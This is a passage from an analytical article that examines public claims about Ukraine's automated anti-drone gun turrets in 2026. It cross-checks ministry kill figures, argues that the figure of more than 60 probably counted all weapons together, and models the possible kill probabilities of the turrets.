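The Forbes version also gives the turret a pointing accuracy of 17 microradians and equates this with less than a tenth of an inch at 1,000 yards, but the angle spans about 0.6 inches (16 mm) at that distance. Even 0.6 inches would be very accurate, but pointing accuracy doesn't help predict how often the turret hits, because errors in estimating the drone's speed and the bullet's flight time can be dozens of times larger.

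In February 2026, UNITED24's *Sky Sentinel Fundraiser Completed* (2026) announced that donors had paid for 22 turrets. Automated turrets were in use around Kyiv by 2 June, when Russia attacked Ukraine with 656 drones and 73 missiles in one night. The head of the Kyiv regional administration said that the new turrets, as well as other air defences, had shot down targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys newest automated remote-controlled turrets in Kyiv Oblast* (2026). The official credited the teams of Clean Sky, a regional anti-drone project, with shooting down nearly 100 drones that night, but gave no separate figure for the turrets.

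President Zelensky said on 4 October that the capital had more than 12 turrets. The next day Yurii Ihnat, the air force spokesman, said on television that turrets had shot down jet drones, including the Geran-5, the newest type. Farrell (2026), in *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*, quotes Ihnat as saying that artificial intelligence "has eliminated human error". This is an overstatement, because people still align the sensors, set the limits and decide which aircraft are friendly.

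Ihnat's account is more persuasive on whether turrets can engage fast jet drones. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reports that he had doubted they could until combat produced convincing results, and that he stressed the turrets' short range. However, he speaks for the service that operates them. According to Жоров (2026), in *Україна почала збивати реактивні "Шахеди" з турелей*, Ihnat said Russia had launched nearly 50 jet drones on each of the two previous nights. He gave no number of kills, so the announcement would fit either two or twenty kills per hundred drones.

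On 23 November an anti-aircraft brigade said its ground robot had shot down a jet-powered Shahed (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). A single kill would show that the robot can shoot one down, but not how reliably.

### The figure of more than 60

The defence ministry made its most specific claim on 29 October, reported in Укрінформ's *Приватна ППО знищила вже понад 60 цілей за допомогою автоматизованих турелей* (2026). The ministry said turrets had destroyed more than 60 targets within private air defence, a programme in which companies guard their own sites under air force command. It said turrets had also destroyed dozens of drones over Kyiv in the previous month.

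Two weeks earlier, the ministry had given the same figure for all the private teams together. *Частная ПВО в Украине* (Бережная, 2026) reports that these teams had destroyed more than 60 targets as of 14 October, mainly with interceptor drones and automated turrets. Vivdych noticed that the figures matched. If interceptors made some of those kills, the turrets had made fewer than the total by that date.

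Both statements could be true if the turrets caught up in the following two weeks. The programme's growth makes that unlikely:

| Date in 2026 | Targets that private teams claimed, all weapons | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About June | More than 20 | Sereda, in *Private air defence units against Russian drones* |
| August | More than 50 | Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s private air defense has quadrupled since spring* (2026) |
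| 14 October | More than 60 | Бережная |

The total rose by only about ten between August and mid-October. For the turrets alone to have reached 60 by 29 October, they must have made nearly all the earlier kills or an exceptional number in the last fortnight. More likely, someone at the ministry credited the turrets with the total for all weapons. Until the ministry publishes a breakdown, 60 is best treated as a rough upper limit for the private turrets in mid-October.

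The 60 and the "dozens" over Kyiv can't reliably be added together either, because private teams also work near the capital and the same drone may appear in both figures. The ministry did not say how many of the Kyiv kills were jets, propeller Shaheds or unarmed decoys.

### From kills to a kill probability

No public source appears to count how many times a Ukrainian turret fired at a drone and failed to bring it down. The closest figure covers private air defence as a whole. In August 2026 an officer of the armed forces said that private teams had completed nearly 400 combat shifts and shot down more than 50 targets, according to *Private air defense companies have already shot down more than 50*. That is about one kill every eight shifts. The figure doesn't separate shifts in which no drone came near from those in which the crew fired and missed, so it reflects how busy the teams were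 more than how well they shot.

Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps reported that interceptor drones brought down 9 of the 16 Shaheds in its zone in one September, or 56% (95% confidence interval 30 to 80%). This is the share of arriving drones that were shot down, not the success rate per launch, because some interceptors may have missed and some Shaheds may have passed without being chased.

If "dozens" of kills by the Kyiv turrets means 36, and each engagement uses 34 rounds (two bursts of two seconds each), turrets with very different performance could have produced that total.

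| Engagements in the month | Kill probability | Rounds fired |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 1,400 |
| 72 | 50% | 2,400 |
| 360 | 10% | 12,200 |
| 3,600 | 1% | 122,000 |

The last row is implausible because 12 turrets would have to make 120 engagements every night, or ten each. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet Shaheds and 4,455 propeller-driven attack drones and decoys. If a third of the jets got through, as Katola reports, Russia launched about 4,000 of them. That makes roughly 270 drones a night over the whole country, plus the propeller drones that got through. Nearly half of them would have had to fly within a kilometre of one of a dozen guns in Kyiv. If the ministry's claim is roughly right, the turrets stop at least a few per cent of the drones they fire at, but the record does not rule out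 10%, 50% or 90%.

The October totals don't narrow this further. Even if all 36 kills were jets, they would be 1.3% of the jets intercepted, about what one would expect from a dozen short-range guns in one city. The ministry credits October's shootdowns to aircraft, missile units, mobile fire groups, drone operators and jamming, and does not list turrets separately. Most of the roughly 1,300 jets that got through probably never came within range of a turret, so they can't be counted as turret failures.

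Ukraine has good reasons to keep its turrets' performance figures secret, since a published miss rate would help Russia choose its drones' routes. It could still share them privately with the governments that supply its weapons. The useful figures are how many drones came within each turret's range in a month, how many it fired at, how many rounds it used and how many wrecks crews found. Figures for ammunition deliveries alone would help, because stock records would clearly show the difference between 1,400 rounds and 12,200. Britain is in a good position to ask because it has promised Ukraine more than 20 remotely guided counter-drone turrets from Estonia in 2026.
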